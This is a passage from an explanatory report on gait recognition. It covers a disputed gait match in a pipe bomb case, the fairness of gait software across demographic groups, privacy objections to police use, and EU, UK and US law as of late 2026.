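| Hip extension | 20° | 19° | 95% |
| Average | | | 94% |

None of these differences would be unusual between two strangers, and the differences in angle are smaller than the error of laboratory motion capture. A match on speed also adds no information once cadence and step length match, because speed is cadence multiplied by step length.

To turn the score into a likelihood ratio, the analyst would have needed test pairs of videos, each with one video of a person at night in a hood and backpack and one of a person on duty in uniform. Some pairs would show the same person twice, and others would show two people of similar height and build. If 60% of the same-person pairs and 20% of the different-person pairs scored about 94%, the likelihood ratio would be 3. If only 0.1% of the different-person pairs did, it would be 600. The published result is compatible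 with either ratio.

Even a ratio of 600 would not have justified the headline. If 500,000 people could have been the bomber and there was no other evidence against the officer, that ratio would raise the probability that she was the bomber to about 0.1%. A probability of 94% would require a ratio of nearly 8 million, far more than the British database of gait features could support.

If the analyst's percentages were probabilities, going from 94% to 98% would triple the odds, from about 16 to 1 to 49 to 1. That is equivalent to adding a second piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3. He had no published test results to justify such an increase. Blaze News described the higher figure as combining the software's analysis with "human intelligence", which could mean the analyst's own judgement or information from sources. If it meant information from sources, the percentage was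 not based only on gait.

### Clothing and sex

Clothing made the gaits harder to compare. A loose top hides the hips, which makes hip extension hard to measure. The steel pipe bomb still in the backpack may have changed how the bomber walked, and the officer may have been wearing heavy boots and protective equipment because she was on duty during a riot. Ageing was not a problem because the recordings, except for the football footage, were only a day apart.

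The difference in clothes could make the match more impressive if tests had shown that this software rarely gives strangers high scores when their clothes hide the body. Without such tests, it is just as possible that the software estimated the hidden joint positions, and that its estimates made two different people look alike.

The football footage is even less suitable because players run, turn and stop, and under the British code of practice analysts should not compare walking with running. The clip also predates the footage of the bomber by more than three years.

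The analyst should have treated the bomber's sex as unknown when making the comparison. Laboratory systems can usually tell men from women by their gait, but Blaze News did not report any attempt to classify the bomber this way. The listed measurements also did not include shoulder width, hip width or the sideways tilt of the pelvis. The comparison may therefore have missed differences that would have counted against a match with a woman.

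When the FBI announced Cole's arrest, it said the bomber was a man. If that is right, the software gave a high match score to a man and a woman, even though strangers of different sexes should generally be easier to tell apart than strangers of the same sex. That would be a reason to doubt the comparison, but one mistake can't show how often the software is wrong.

### A suspect chosen for her walk

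According to Law&Crime, Baker told the *New York Times* that he had simply compared two people whose walks looked alike to him on video. Two weeks before the story appeared, Blaze News had told intelligence officials that the officer's distinctive walk, slight limp and height matched the bomber's. If the reporters chose her because she walked like the bomber, a high score was to be expected and added little evidence that she was the bomber.

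If 1% of strangers would score 94% or more against the bomber, someone who watched footage of 200 strangers would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one who would score that high. If the searcher then sent only the most similar walker for analysis, the score would look rare, even though the search had made it likely. Nobody has published how many people Baker watched before he noticed the officer.

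A fairer test would have given the analyst clips of the officer and perhaps ten other people of similar height, including some with leg injuries, without revealing who was under suspicion. The analyst would also have chosen what to measure before seeing any of the clips. If several of the others had scored above 90%, the story would have looked much weaker.

The FBI had already investigated another person who seemed to fit. Blaze News' *Brian Cole Jr.'s physical presence, posture, mannerisms are no match* (2026) recounts a passage from *Injustice*, a book by two *Washington Post* reporters, in which agents tracing the bomber's shoes found a gym employee who lived nearby and had lied about a leg injury. They wondered whether the injury explained the bomber's odd walk, but ruled him out after finding no other ties to the case. The agents treated his walk as a reason to look for more evidence,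 which is about as much as a resemblance like this can support.

The officer accuses the reporters of twisting facts to fit a story they had already settled on, while Baker says he "had no bias whatsoever". The court may have to decide who is right, but the comparison has the same problem either way, because an honest reporter who picks the most similar walker will also get a high score.

### What the public record cannot settle

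The officer and the bomber may walk alike. Blaze News reported that the officer had a slight limp in her right leg after breaking it in 2015, and later described the bomber as dragging the right leg. But the bomber could also have walked that way because of the load, the shoes or an attempt at disguise.

The software may also give high scores to most pairs of people, it may have measured the joints badly, or the analyst's choices of clips and frames may have favoured a match. Any of these could have produced the 94%, alone or together. To find out which did, independent researchers would need the original clips and the software, and would have to run the same comparison on Cole and a large group of other people.

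### The same outlet's case for Cole

In early 2026, after retracting the accusation, Blaze News used gait again, this time to argue that Cole was not the bomber. Baker and Hanneman compared the bomber's footage with police body-camera video of Cole after a 2024 traffic accident. They reported that Cole's feet turned outward, while the bomber's tended to turn inward. They also reported that Cole's stride looked shorter and that he did not drag his right leg. A shop owner who had known Cole for years told them that Cole did not walk like the bomber.

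A clear difference in foot angle could be useful evidence in Cole's favor, especially since his relative said he had long walked that way. But the reporters had only short clips of him walking, recorded more than three years after the bombing. They also acknowledged that the footage of the bomber was poor, cropped in places and altered in frame rate. They again gave no error rate, so readers can't tell how often two recordings of the same person would differ this much.

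They supported their argument with studies of how autistic people walk on average, which are weak evidence of how one autistic man walks. They also cited a company's claim that its gait software is 98.3% accurate, but reported no test of that software on Cole.

Their article also mentions two eyewitnesses who described the bomber as a white man. The reporters treat this as evidence that the bomber was not Cole, who is black. It would also be evidence that the bomber was not the officer, who is a woman.

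## Does gait recognition treat some groups unfairly?

Gait recognition probably makes more mistakes about some groups than others, but almost nobody has measured the difference. No published study seems to compare how often gait software confuses strangers on surveillance video across groups that differ in ethnicity, disability or religious dress. The best evidence of a difference comes from face recognition, where false matches are often more common in some groups, and from gaps in the data used to train and test gait systems.

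### What unfairness means for a biometric system

Researchers usually look for two kinds of unfairness in error rates. A system may wrongly match different people more often in one group than in another (unequal false match rates), or it may fail to recognise the same person more often in one group (unequal false non-match rates). Even equal error rates can have unequal consequences, for example if the police record one group more often than another.

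For an innocent person in a police search, the false match rate matters most, because a false match can make that person a suspect. Suppose the police search two galleries of 10,000 innocent people each, using the same threshold. The false match rate is 0.1% in one gallery (group A) and 0.5% in the other (group B). The search will return about 10 wrong candidates from group A and 50 from group B. If the police run 100 searches for different culprits, and the results are independent, the chance that an innocent person is falsely matched at least once is 10% in group A and 39% in group B.

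A false non-match usually helps a guilty person, but it can also harm an innocent one. If a man's alibi is a video of someone walking through a railway station at the time of the crime, he needs the system to recognise him.

The mix of people in the gallery also matters. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* describes a face recognition test in which false matches were almost four times as likely among women as among men. False matches between a woman and a man were about a tenth as likely as those between two women or two men. The gap between the sexes grew when women made up 75% or 90% of the gallery.

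If the gallery contains more people from one group, searches for culprits from that group can return more wrong candidates, even if the software is equally accurate for both groups. Suppose the false match rate is 0.1% for two strangers in the same group and 0.01% for strangers in different groups, and the gallery contains 9,000 people from group B and 1,000 from group A. A search for a culprit from group B will return about 9.1 wrong candidates, nearly all from group B. A search for a culprit from group A will return about 1.9.

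### The standard for measuring the gap

ISO/IEC 19795-10 (ISO, 2024) is an international standard for measuring how the performance of biometric systems varies between demographic groups. Testers calculate each group's false match rate and false non-match rate, then compare them. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) states that the standard recommends using one threshold for everyone, and that choosing the best threshold for each group makes a system look fairer than it is.

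The table shows the gap between the false match rates of 0.1% and 0.5% in four ways, using formulas from *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026).

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.5% − 0.1% | 0.4 percentage points |
| Ratio | 0.5 ÷ 0.1 | 5 |
| Highest rate compared with the geometric mean | 0.5 ÷ √(0.5 × 0.1) | 2.2 |
| Gini coefficient (0 means equal rates) | (0.4 + 0.4) ÷ (2 × 2 × 0.6) | 0.33 |

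The difference looks tiny, but it means 40 more wrong candidates per 10,000 people. The ratio is easier to understand, but it becomes unstable when the lowest rate is close to zero. Öztürk and colleagues note that the standard does not require any single fairness score. It also leaves regulators and buyers to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

A small gap in error rates between groups can mean that a system performs poorly for all of them. Öztürk and colleagues tested general-purpose AI models on pairs of faces and found that some of the least accurate models looked fair because they had high error rates for every group.

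The ISO standard is less complete for gait than for faces. It lists clothing, disease, injury and disability as relevant but does not explicitly discuss them. A knee injury, for example, can change someone's whole walk but is unlikely to affect face recognition.

### Who is in the datasets

A developer can measure a gap between groups only if the test data include enough people from each. These are some of the gait datasets that researchers use.

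| Dataset | People | Share of women | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-B | 124 | About 25% | A coat is the only change of clothing |
| OULP-Age | 63,846 | 51% | Few elderly people; one recording each |
| GREW | 26,345 | About half | One day in July |
| MultiGait | 199 | 40% | Nobody over 34; nobody who needs a walking aid |
| GaitFace | 70 | 46% | Few people with darker skin |

Most datasets also each come from one place. CASIA-B is from a Chinese laboratory, and OULP-Age is from a Japanese museum. Todt and colleagues report that 73.4% of MultiGait participants were German. Most of the other nationalities they list account for one or two people each, so the data can't show whether the systems work equally well for people of those nationalities.

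Guo and colleagues acknowledge that GREW is "inevitably biased" in race, age group and dress because of where and when they filmed. Their clothing labels cover sleeve length, trousers, shorts and skirts, so researchers could not use them to measure how well the software recognises women in saris, for example. The labels do not cover disability either.

*GaitFace*, published in July 2026, presents a dataset meant to allow fairness tests. Researchers at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland filmed 70 volunteers outdoors from up to 100 metres away, in two sessions several weeks apart. They recorded each person's age, gender and skin colour so others could compare results between groups. Women made up 45.7% of the volunteers, but most of the group had lighter skin, which the researchers attribute to the local population.

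This gap is more serious because the researchers designed the dataset for border control, with part of their funding coming from Frontex, the European Union's border agency. Travellers at a border are likely to have a wider range of skin colours, clothes and ages than volunteers at a Swiss institute.

*GaitFace* does not report accuracy by group, and its gait results are poor overall. The best system, DeepGaitV2, averaged 28.7% rank-1 accuracy on normal walking when the gallery and probe came from different sessions, compared with 1.4% for a random guess among 70 people. The dataset is also too small to reveal moderate gaps between groups. With one search per person and an accuracy of 29%, the results for the 32 women and 38 men could easily differ by 20 percentage points by chance.

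### Why there are so few audits

Drozdowski (2021) says in *The Watchlist Imbalance Effect in Biometric Face Identification* that the vast majority of research on fairness in biometrics is about faces. A review by ISO (2021) of how demographic factors affect biometric systems includes only technologies for which ISO had figures. It has chapters on faces, fingerprints and irises, but none on gait. It also leaves out the effects of disease, injury, and religious and cultural norms.

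Guo and colleagues' comparison of accuracy by sex and age group in GREW is the closest thing to an audit of gait software, but it has two serious weaknesses as a test of fairness. The results are rank-1 accuracies, which do not show how often the software would match an innocent person. Annotators also guessed each person's sex and age from the video, although ISO advises testers not to infer a person's group from the same recording the system analyses.

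Two studies of software that recognises people by their whole body measure how much information about gender, pose and body mass index (weight relative to height) its output contains. *A Quantitative Evaluation of the Expressivity of BMI, Pose and Gender* (2025) uses BRIAR, a dataset with videos of 887 male and 1,190 female subjects, some filmed from up to a kilometre away. *AttriBE* (2026) adds a second dataset with videos of 251 people, including infrared footage. These measurements can help find possible causes of unfairness, but they do not show whether heavy people, for example, get more false matches than thin people.

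*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) shows what a proper audit involves. The researchers tested five products that compare a selfie with the photo on an identity document, using 3,991 participants who reported their own race, gender, age and skin tone. They calculated how far each group's rate of wrongful rejection could differ from the average by chance. For one product, the average was 15.8% and chance could explain rates up to 21.3%, but the rates for Black participants and for people with the darkest skin were higher. Another product wrongly rejected 53.1% of all participants. Even this audit did not measure false matches, which matter most in a police search.

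### Which groups are most at risk?

**People in robes, saris or loose religious dress** may face both false matches and missed matches. A long robe hides the legs and fills the gap between them, much as a coat does, so two strangers in similar robes may get a high match score. Two recordings of the same person, one in a robe and one in trousers, may get a low score. People who wear religious dress every day will probably also wear it in the gallery, so they risk a false match in every search for a culprit in similar dress.

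The evidence about coats makes this likely, but no one seems to have tested it directly. *Cyber-Forensic Review of Human Footprint and Gait for Personal Identification* (2022) lists the clothes in a dataset of 48 people designed to test changes of clothing. They include raincoats, skirts, down jackets and baggy trousers, but no robes or saris. Another dataset, TUM-IITKGP, includes one video of each of its 35 people in a gown. *BGaitR-Net* (2021) used that dataset to test recognition when something blocks the camera's view, but left out the gown videos.

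Missed matches are easiest to predict for **children**, because their bodies change so much as they grow, but nobody seems to have measured how often software fails to recognise them as a result. There is even less evidence on whether it confuses children with each other.

**Old people** may also be harder to recognise, though the evidence is mixed. GaitSet was slightly less accurate for them in GREW, while the accuracy of the newer SPOSGait differed little by age. Biometric Update's *Researchers improve gait biometrics recognition rates for older people* reports a study in which an individual's gait varied significantly more in old age. That would make false non-matches more likely, but the study used wearable sensors, so the effect may differ on video.

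**Disabled people** are probably at risk of both errors, but the direct evidence is weakest for them. *Uniqueness of gait kinematics in a cohort study* lists illness among the influences on how people walk, and *Recognition of Human Gait Under Asymmetric Loading* names disease as a factor that can affect recognition. Neither statement includes an error rate. A person's walk may change with pain or tiredness, or depend on whether they use a stick that day. If the stick appears in the silhouette, the software could treat it as part of the body. Someone who always uses a wheelchair has no walking gait to compare, so the software cannot match them or support their alibi.

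### Does a limp make someone easier to identify or easier to accuse?

If a culprit and a suspect share a rare limp, the resemblance is stronger evidence than a resemblance between two ordinary walks. But the limp also draws attention to innocent people who limp in a similar way.

Suppose 1% of people have a similar limp, and the police search a gallery of 10,000. Suppose also that the software falsely matches two strangers 0.1% of the time if neither limps, 5% of the time if both do, and never if only one does. (These rates are invented.) When the culprit limps, the software wrongly returns about five of the 100 people in the gallery who limp, and nobody without a limp. An innocent person with a limp then has a 1 in 20 chance of a false match, which is 50 times the 0.1% risk that people without a limp face when the culprit does not limp.

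Averaging over all searches would hide this. If 1% of culprits limp, the average false match rate is 0.05% for an innocent person with a limp and about 0.1% for everyone else. An auditor who reported only these averages might conclude that the system favoured people who limp. To find the problem, the auditor would have to compare people who limp with each other.

The training data could make the problem worse. A network trained on few people with a limp may not learn to tell one limp from another, so it may give these people similar gait signatures. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

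People can make the same mistake without software. In the pipe bomb case, the former police officer's slight limp and the gym employee's leg injury each helped make an innocent person look suspicious.

The risk may extend to illnesses that are less obvious than a limp. In *A Gait Foundation Model Predicts Multi-System Health Phenotypes from 3D Skeletal Motion*, Gabet, Kohn and colleagues (2026) used a depth camera to record 3,414 adults performing five movement tasks. The numbers their model computed from these movements significantly predicted 1,980 of 3,210 health and body measurements. Gait also improved predictions of diagnoses and medication use. If police software picks up the same information, it may rate strangers with the same illness as more alike. But statistically significant predictions can still be weak, and ordinary surveillance video contains much less detail than these recordings.

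### Do silhouettes prevent racial bias?

A silhouette contains no skin colour, so a system that uses only silhouettes avoids some forms of racial bias, though not necessarily all. Shared skin colour cannot lead it to match two strangers, and it cannot learn to ignore differences between dark-skinned faces.

But race can affect a silhouette in other ways. Hairstyles, customary dress and average body proportions may differ between ethnic groups, and all of them can change the outline. Zhang, Wang and Bhanu, in *Ethnicity Classification Based on Gait Using Multi-view Fusion*, set out to determine ethnicity from gait energy images, which are averages of silhouettes. In Zhang, Wang and Zhang's *Ethnicity classification based on a hierarchical fusion*, the system tries gait first and examines the face only if gait fails to give an answer. If such a classifier works, the outline still contains information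 about ethnicity. (It may also be detecting the clothes or the place of filming, if these differed between groups.)

Skin colour could also affect how accurately the software separates a person from the background in ordinary video to make the silhouette. The software might make more mistakes when dark skin or clothing blends into a dark street, and those mistakes would remain in the silhouette after it removed the colour. This seems not to have been tested in any published study of gait recognition. The newest gait systems also use colour video directly, so the argument about silhouettes does not apply to them.

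None of this proves that silhouette systems have higher false match rates for any ethnic group, and it isn't safe to guess which group would be worst affected. In one of Öztürk and colleagues' two face tests, white people had the highest equal error rate in five of the eight AI models analysed, unlike the usual pattern in face recognition. Only a test on gait recordings from several ethnic groups could settle the question.

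### What could make it fairer?

**Balanced data** would help developers find gaps and perhaps reduce them. Guo and colleagues suggest that others can select balanced groups from GREW because it is large. That works for sex, but not for groups who were never filmed. Computer-generated walkers could fill some gaps. *BarbieGait* has 521 of them, aged 5 to 80 and weighing 15 to 115 kg, each with 100 outfits. Developers could add robes and saris fairly easily, but a realistic limp would be harder, and they would still need real recordings to check the results.

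Equal numbers of examples from each group do not guarantee equal error rates. If everyone in one group wears similar loose clothes, their outlines contain less information about who they are, and more examples may not make up for that.

**Group-specific score normalisation** adjusts match scores to make false match rates more equal. Linghu, de Freitas Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, tested several versions, including this one:

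adjusted score = (match score − *μ*) ÷ *σ*

*μ* is the average score for strangers in the same group, and *σ* is the standard deviation of those scores. Suppose strangers' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.50 in group A and 0.60 in group B, and a standard deviation of 0.10 in both. At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate is 0.13% in group A and 2.3% in group B. If the police require an adjusted score of 3, the threshold is 0.80 for group A and 0.90 for group B, and the false match rate is 0.13% in both.

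The drawback is that the system misses more matches in group B. If scores for the same person average 0.85 in both groups, with the same standard deviation, the false non-match rate in group B rises from 31% to 69%. Linghu and colleagues likewise found that methods based only on strangers' scores can make same-person scores less equal between groups, so they also tried methods that use both kinds of score. Their techniques generally improved fairness without reducing accuracy across five face recognition networks, but the researchers did not test them on gait.

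The method also requires the system to know which group a person belongs to. The police may have a record of someone's sex, but they are less likely to have a reliable record of a limp or of the person's usual clothing. A wrong label would lead to the wrong adjustment. Treating people differently by group may also be controversial, even when the aim is to equalize error rates.

**Reporting results by subgroup** would show police and courts where a system is unreliable, though it would not fix the system. The reports would need to give false match rates for similar strangers, such as two old women or two men in robes. To show with 95% confidence that a false match rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 independent comparisons with no false matches. A group of 78 people provides 3,003 pairs, but each person appears in 77 of them, so the comparisons are not independent and the tester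 would need more than 78 people.

**Refusing untested cases** is the remedy police could adopt soonest. If nobody has tested a system on people in robes or people who use a stick, an operator can decline to run the comparison. This would prevent some false accusations without any new data, but some victims of crime, and some innocent people who need support for an alibi, could not benefit from the software. Police should record how often they refuse cases for each group, so that developers can include the groups with high refusal rates in the next test.

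## What are the civil-liberties objections, and what does the law allow?

Campaigners object that gait recognition could identify people in public who have covered their faces and never agreed to be identified. The EU's AI Act covers gait and has restricted live searches by police since February 2025, but its rules for searching recorded footage do not apply until December 2027. Britain is still preparing a law, many American rules cover only faces, and China allows identification in public places for public security. Neither campaigners nor supporters can properly test their claims, because nobody has published reliable error rates for gait software on ordinary street footage.

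### The objections

People can leave their phones at home, but cameras can still record how they walk in public. The campaign group Privacy International warns that police could use gait to monitor and identify people from about 50 metres away without their knowledge or consent (Privacy International's *How gait recognition technology can be used at a protest*). As early as 2012, Nick Pickles, then director of the British group Big Brother Watch, called the technology "a real threat to privacy", according to Biometric Update's *New biometric gait recognition research conducted in U.K*.

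Privacy International tells protesters that baggy clothes hide their body shape only to some extent, that software can still detect each person's "unique movement", and that faking a limp will not prevent this. It cites no tests for these claims. A change of outfit makes even leading silhouette systems less accurate, and none of the main benchmarks includes a faked limp. Overstating the technology can also harm the people Privacy International wants to protect, because a juror who believed that every walk is unique would give a gait match far too much weight.

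The objection about consent doesn't depend on accuracy, because to find one person in a crowd, the software has to compute a gait signature for everyone who walks past. Replacing video with depth cameras or lidar would not solve this, since these supposedly privacy-friendly sensors recognised people at least as well as video in the MultiGait tests.

The loss of anonymity matters most at protests. Privacy International's *Can we be free to protest* compares surveillance of a march to showing the police an ID card before joining it, and points out that someone who covers their face may still be recognisable by their walk. In its submission to a British government consultation, Privacy International (2026) argues that people who know they are under surveillance may stay away from protests or avoid certain groups.

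If police used gait recognition to identify masked marchers, most of the matches could be wrong. Suppose 10,000 people march, and the police compare each of them with a watchlist of 100 people, 20 of whom are marching. If the system recognises 60% of those 20 and falsely matches 0.1% of pairs of strangers (both rates are invented), it will produce 12 correct matches and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one match in 84 would be right. The police would learn little, but they might question hundreds of people who were not on the list.

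Following a marcher through the city is easier than naming one, because people rarely change clothes during a march and gait systems do much better when clothes stay the same. Police could use gait to link a masked marcher to a clip from an hour later, in which the same person has taken off the mask or is getting into a car, and then identify them by their face or number plate. This would not require a database of known walks. The objection is therefore strongest against tracking over a few hours, and weaker against naming a masked stranger from footage recorded months apart.

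Police can also search footage that someone recorded for another purpose. Privacy International gives the example of protest videos on social media, and warns that police could build a new database of people who attend protests. A shop that installs a camera to deter thieves may keep footage that becomes searchable by gait only years later, when the people in it can no longer object. Clothing changes and ageing incidentally give them some protection by making old recordings harder to match, but this protection shrinks as software improves, because police can search the same footage again.

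A walk can also reveal things about people that they have not chosen to disclose. Laurie Smith and Hannah Picton of Nesta, a British innovation charity, say gait recognition could help monitor older people for signs of illness, which might let them live independently for longer (Smith and Picton). But a camera operator could use the same ability to look for illness in people who never asked for help. Privacy International wants a ban on sorting people by protected characteristics, such as race or disability, and on police use of "inferential" technology, which draws conclusions about people from their bodies or movements.

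The evidence for this objection varies by trait. Software can usually identify a walker's sex and roughly estimate their age, but no published test seems to show that a street camera could reveal a particular illness. Even a wrong guess can do harm, for example if an officer treats an unsteady walk as a sign of drunkenness.

### The case for police use

Supporters say gait recognition would help most against robbers and terrorists who cover their faces, an argument Biometric Update reported in 2012. Britain's Home Office (2025) makes a broader case for biometrics in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, noting that police use DNA and fingerprints every day to identify offenders, solve old cases and clear innocent people.

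Ministers' figures are for facial recognition, not gait recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, with 173 arrests in about six months, and reports a 10.5% fall in crime in the area from the previous year. That comparison can't show that the cameras caused the fall, because crime may have fallen elsewhere too. Privacy International compares arrests in London with the number of people scanned. It counts 962 arrests in a year in which police scanned more than three million people, or roughly one for every 3,100, and 57% of those arrested already had a court warrant against them.

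None of this shows how useful gait recognition would be. It could work from further away than face recognition, but it would probably make more mistakes than a good face system with a clear picture. An officer who can compare a suspect's face with the footage may quickly discover a false match. Police need gait recognition most when the culprit is masked, but the mask prevents that comparison, which is the easiest way to catch a mistake.

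Gait is also a weak way to clear innocent suspects. Suppose a system fails to match 40% of pairs of recordings that show the same person, and correctly rejects 99% of pairs that show different people. A "no match" result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.4, so it reduces the odds that the suspect is the person recorded by only about 60%. That might persuade detectives to look at other suspects as well, but it would not rule out the original suspect.

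The stronger argument is that software could save officers from watching hundreds of hours of video. The Home Office gives the example of searching a high street's footage for a wanted person's jacket, and gait software could search for a person's walk in a similar way. If 300 hours of video contain 20,000 walking people and the software picks out the 200 most similar, an officer who spends 15 seconds on each can check them in 50 minutes. The culprit is probably wearing the same clothes throughout, and gait systems work fairly well in those conditions. A wrong candidate wastes only 15 seconds of an officer's time. But the software intrudes on privacy because it analyses the bodies of all 20,000 people to produce the list.

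To be lawful in Europe, a gait search must be more than useful. The human rights organisation Liberty stresses in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) that an interference with privacy must be necessary in a democratic society, and that "necessity is not the same thing as utility". It cites Glukhin v Russia, in which the European Court of Human Rights called facial recognition "highly intrusive" and held that live use needs the highest level of justification. A court would probably apply similar reasoning to gait. Poor accuracy would then weaken the police case, because it is hard to argue that a search was necessary if it was unlikely to find the right person.

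### What EU law allows

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers gait. It defines biometric identification as the automated recognition of human features to establish someone's identity by comparison with a database, and it lists gait, posture and body shape among those features, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute. The recognition must be automated, so the definition excludes a podiatrist who compares two videos by eye. It is less clear whether it covers software that compares footage of a robber with footage of one suspect. The Act exempts systems that only confirm people are who they claim to be, and a suspect does not claim to be the robber. But the definition requires a database, and footage of one man is probably not one.

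Some of the Act's rules apply already, and lawmakers have postponed others. This is the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Limits on live identification by police | Apply since 2 February 2025 |
| Enforcement powers of national authorities | Apply since 2 August 2026 |
| Authorisation for later searches of recorded footage | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Accuracy, data quality and human oversight of identification systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
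| Data-protection law | Applies already |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act limits live identification. The limits took effect in February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. Police may use real-time remote biometric identification (identifying people live and at a distance by comparison with a database) in public places for only three purposes: to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to look for suspects in serious crimes. The last purpose covers only listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Armed robbery can qualify, but ordinary burglary is not on the list.

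Even then, the country must have passed a law that permits such searches, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start the search first and request approval within 24 hours. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, so they could not use it at a demonstration to find out who attended.

Recital 17, which the data-protection firm DATUREX reprints, says police can't avoid these limits through "minor delays". A comparison counts as a later search only if it happens after a significant delay. Most criminal investigations that use gait would count as later searches, because detectives usually start with footage of a past crime.

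For later searches, Article 26(10) will require police to get approval from a judge or another authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. They must link each search to a specific offence, and they may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based only on the system's output. But they need no approval to first identify a potential suspect if they rely on objective, verifiable facts linked directly to the offence. Security video of the robber may well count as such a fact, so the search most likely to turn an innocent stranger into a suspect could go ahead without approval.

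These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, this was because the technical standards were not ready. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the delay covers the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 26. Some police forces may have until 2 August 2030, which Cooley gives as the deadline for systems intended for public authorities, although that date probably covers only systems already on the market when the main rules begin.

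Enforcement of the limits on live searches may also be uneven across countries. National authorities received their powers in August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that a country can start enforcement only once it has set up its authority.

The Act does less to stop software from inferring personal traits. Article 5 bans systems that use biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. It does not list sex, age or health, the traits a person's walk seems most likely to reveal. The ban also has an exception for sorting biometric data in law enforcement.

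Data-protection law fills part of the gap until 2027. Article 10 of Directive 2016/680, which governs police data, allows police to process biometric data to identify someone only when strictly necessary, with proper safeguards and a basis in law. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 39* confirms that this rule still applies to identification systems outside the special regime for live police searches. Ordinary video becomes biometric data only when software processes it in a way that can identify people, for example by computing gait signatures. Police who run gait software on an old archive therefore need a legal basis for that step as well as for holding the footage.

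The campaign group Statewatch considers the AI Act a poor model for other countries. Its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* calls the Act's safeguards "at best vague" and at worst easy to circumvent. The exception for first identifications supports that criticism. Liberty, by contrast, wants Britain to adopt an approach similar to the Act's, with the strictest conditions for the most intrusive uses.

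### Britain's planned law

Britain has no statute specifically on police use of gait or facial recognition. Police rely instead on common law and on human rights, equality and data-protection law. The Home Office admits that to understand the rules for live facial recognition on their high street, a Croydon resident would have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and local police papers. The Data Protection Act 2018 includes behavioural characteristics in its definition of biometric data, so it already covers gait signatures that can identify someone.

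The most important precedent is R (Bridges) v South Wales Police. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use of live facial recognition was unlawful, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force had also not done enough to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. A force that bought a gait system today would have the same problem, since hardly anyone has measured how gait recognition errors vary between groups.

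The government consulted on a new law from December 2025 to February 2026. The consultation gave "the way they walk" as an example of how technology might identify unknown people, although Privacy International complained that it did not mention gait analysis. In November 2026 the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promised a statutory framework for biometrics, facial recognition and similar technologies. The framework would apply in England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). Its description is broad enough to include gait, but whether the law covers gait will depend on the text.

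Under the plans, a new watchdog could ask a court to stop a police force from using a technology if the force broke the rules. Independent testers would have to check each technology for bias by age, gender and race. Those checks suit face recognition better than gait recognition, because a gait system may do worst with people who limp or wear long robes. EconoTimes adds that systems would have to be based on sound science. If the watchdog interpreted that as requiring published error rates for strangers of similar build in similar clothes, it seems no current gait system would qualify.

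William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, supports the plans but asks who will judge whether each technology works and is acceptable (*Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, 2026). The government had not yet introduced its Police Reform Bill in Parliament when he published his statement on 17 November.

Campaigners disagree about how the law should treat technologies like gait recognition. Liberty wants broad coverage, because police could otherwise replace facial recognition with a tool that raises the same concerns. Privacy International wants the law to name each technology and Parliament to amend it for new ones. The better choice depends on whether police may use a technology that the law doesn't name. Naming each one is stricter if they may not, but if they may use it without special rules, a list that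 left out gait recognition would create a loophole.

Scotland has its own arrangements because policing is devolved. In September 2026 its biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, called for a new public surveillance strategy. Liang (2026) reports in *Scotland's biometrics commissioner calls for new public surveillance strategy* that live facial recognition and AI analysis of video had outgrown a CCTV framework from 2011. The same applies to gait recognition, because police could run the software on footage from existing cameras. Plastow renewed his call for a law on live facial recognition later that month, according to O'Sullivan (2026) in *Scotland's biometrics commissioner renews call for legislation*.

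Scottish ministers want to settle whether facial recognition is lawful before police start to use it, unlike in England and Wales (Computer Weekly, *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach*, 2026). Webster nevertheless warned O'Sullivan in a November interview that Scotland was in a "perilous position" over the technology (*Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech*, 2026). Scotland does have one rule that can cover gait, Plastow's code of practice for the police, because the law that created his post in 2020 defines biometric data to include behavioural characteristics.

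### American laws written for faces

No federal statute in the United States deals specifically with gait recognition by police. State and city rules vary, and whether they cover gait depends on their definitions.

The best-known biometric privacy law, passed by Illinois in 2008, covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the retina, iris, hand and face. It doesn't list gait or apply to state or local government, so it would not restrict a police gait search. California's consumer privacy law lists "gait patterns", but it regulates businesses. It might give someone rights over a gait signature held by a shopping centre without limiting what the police do with their own footage.

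City bans also differ in whether their wording covers gait. San Francisco's 2019 ban applies to technology that uses a person's face, so software that works from silhouettes falls outside it. Oakland later extended its ban to other kinds of remote biometric recognition, which should include gait. California barred police from using biometric surveillance with body cameras and defined it to include behavioural characteristics, but that law expired at the start of 2023.

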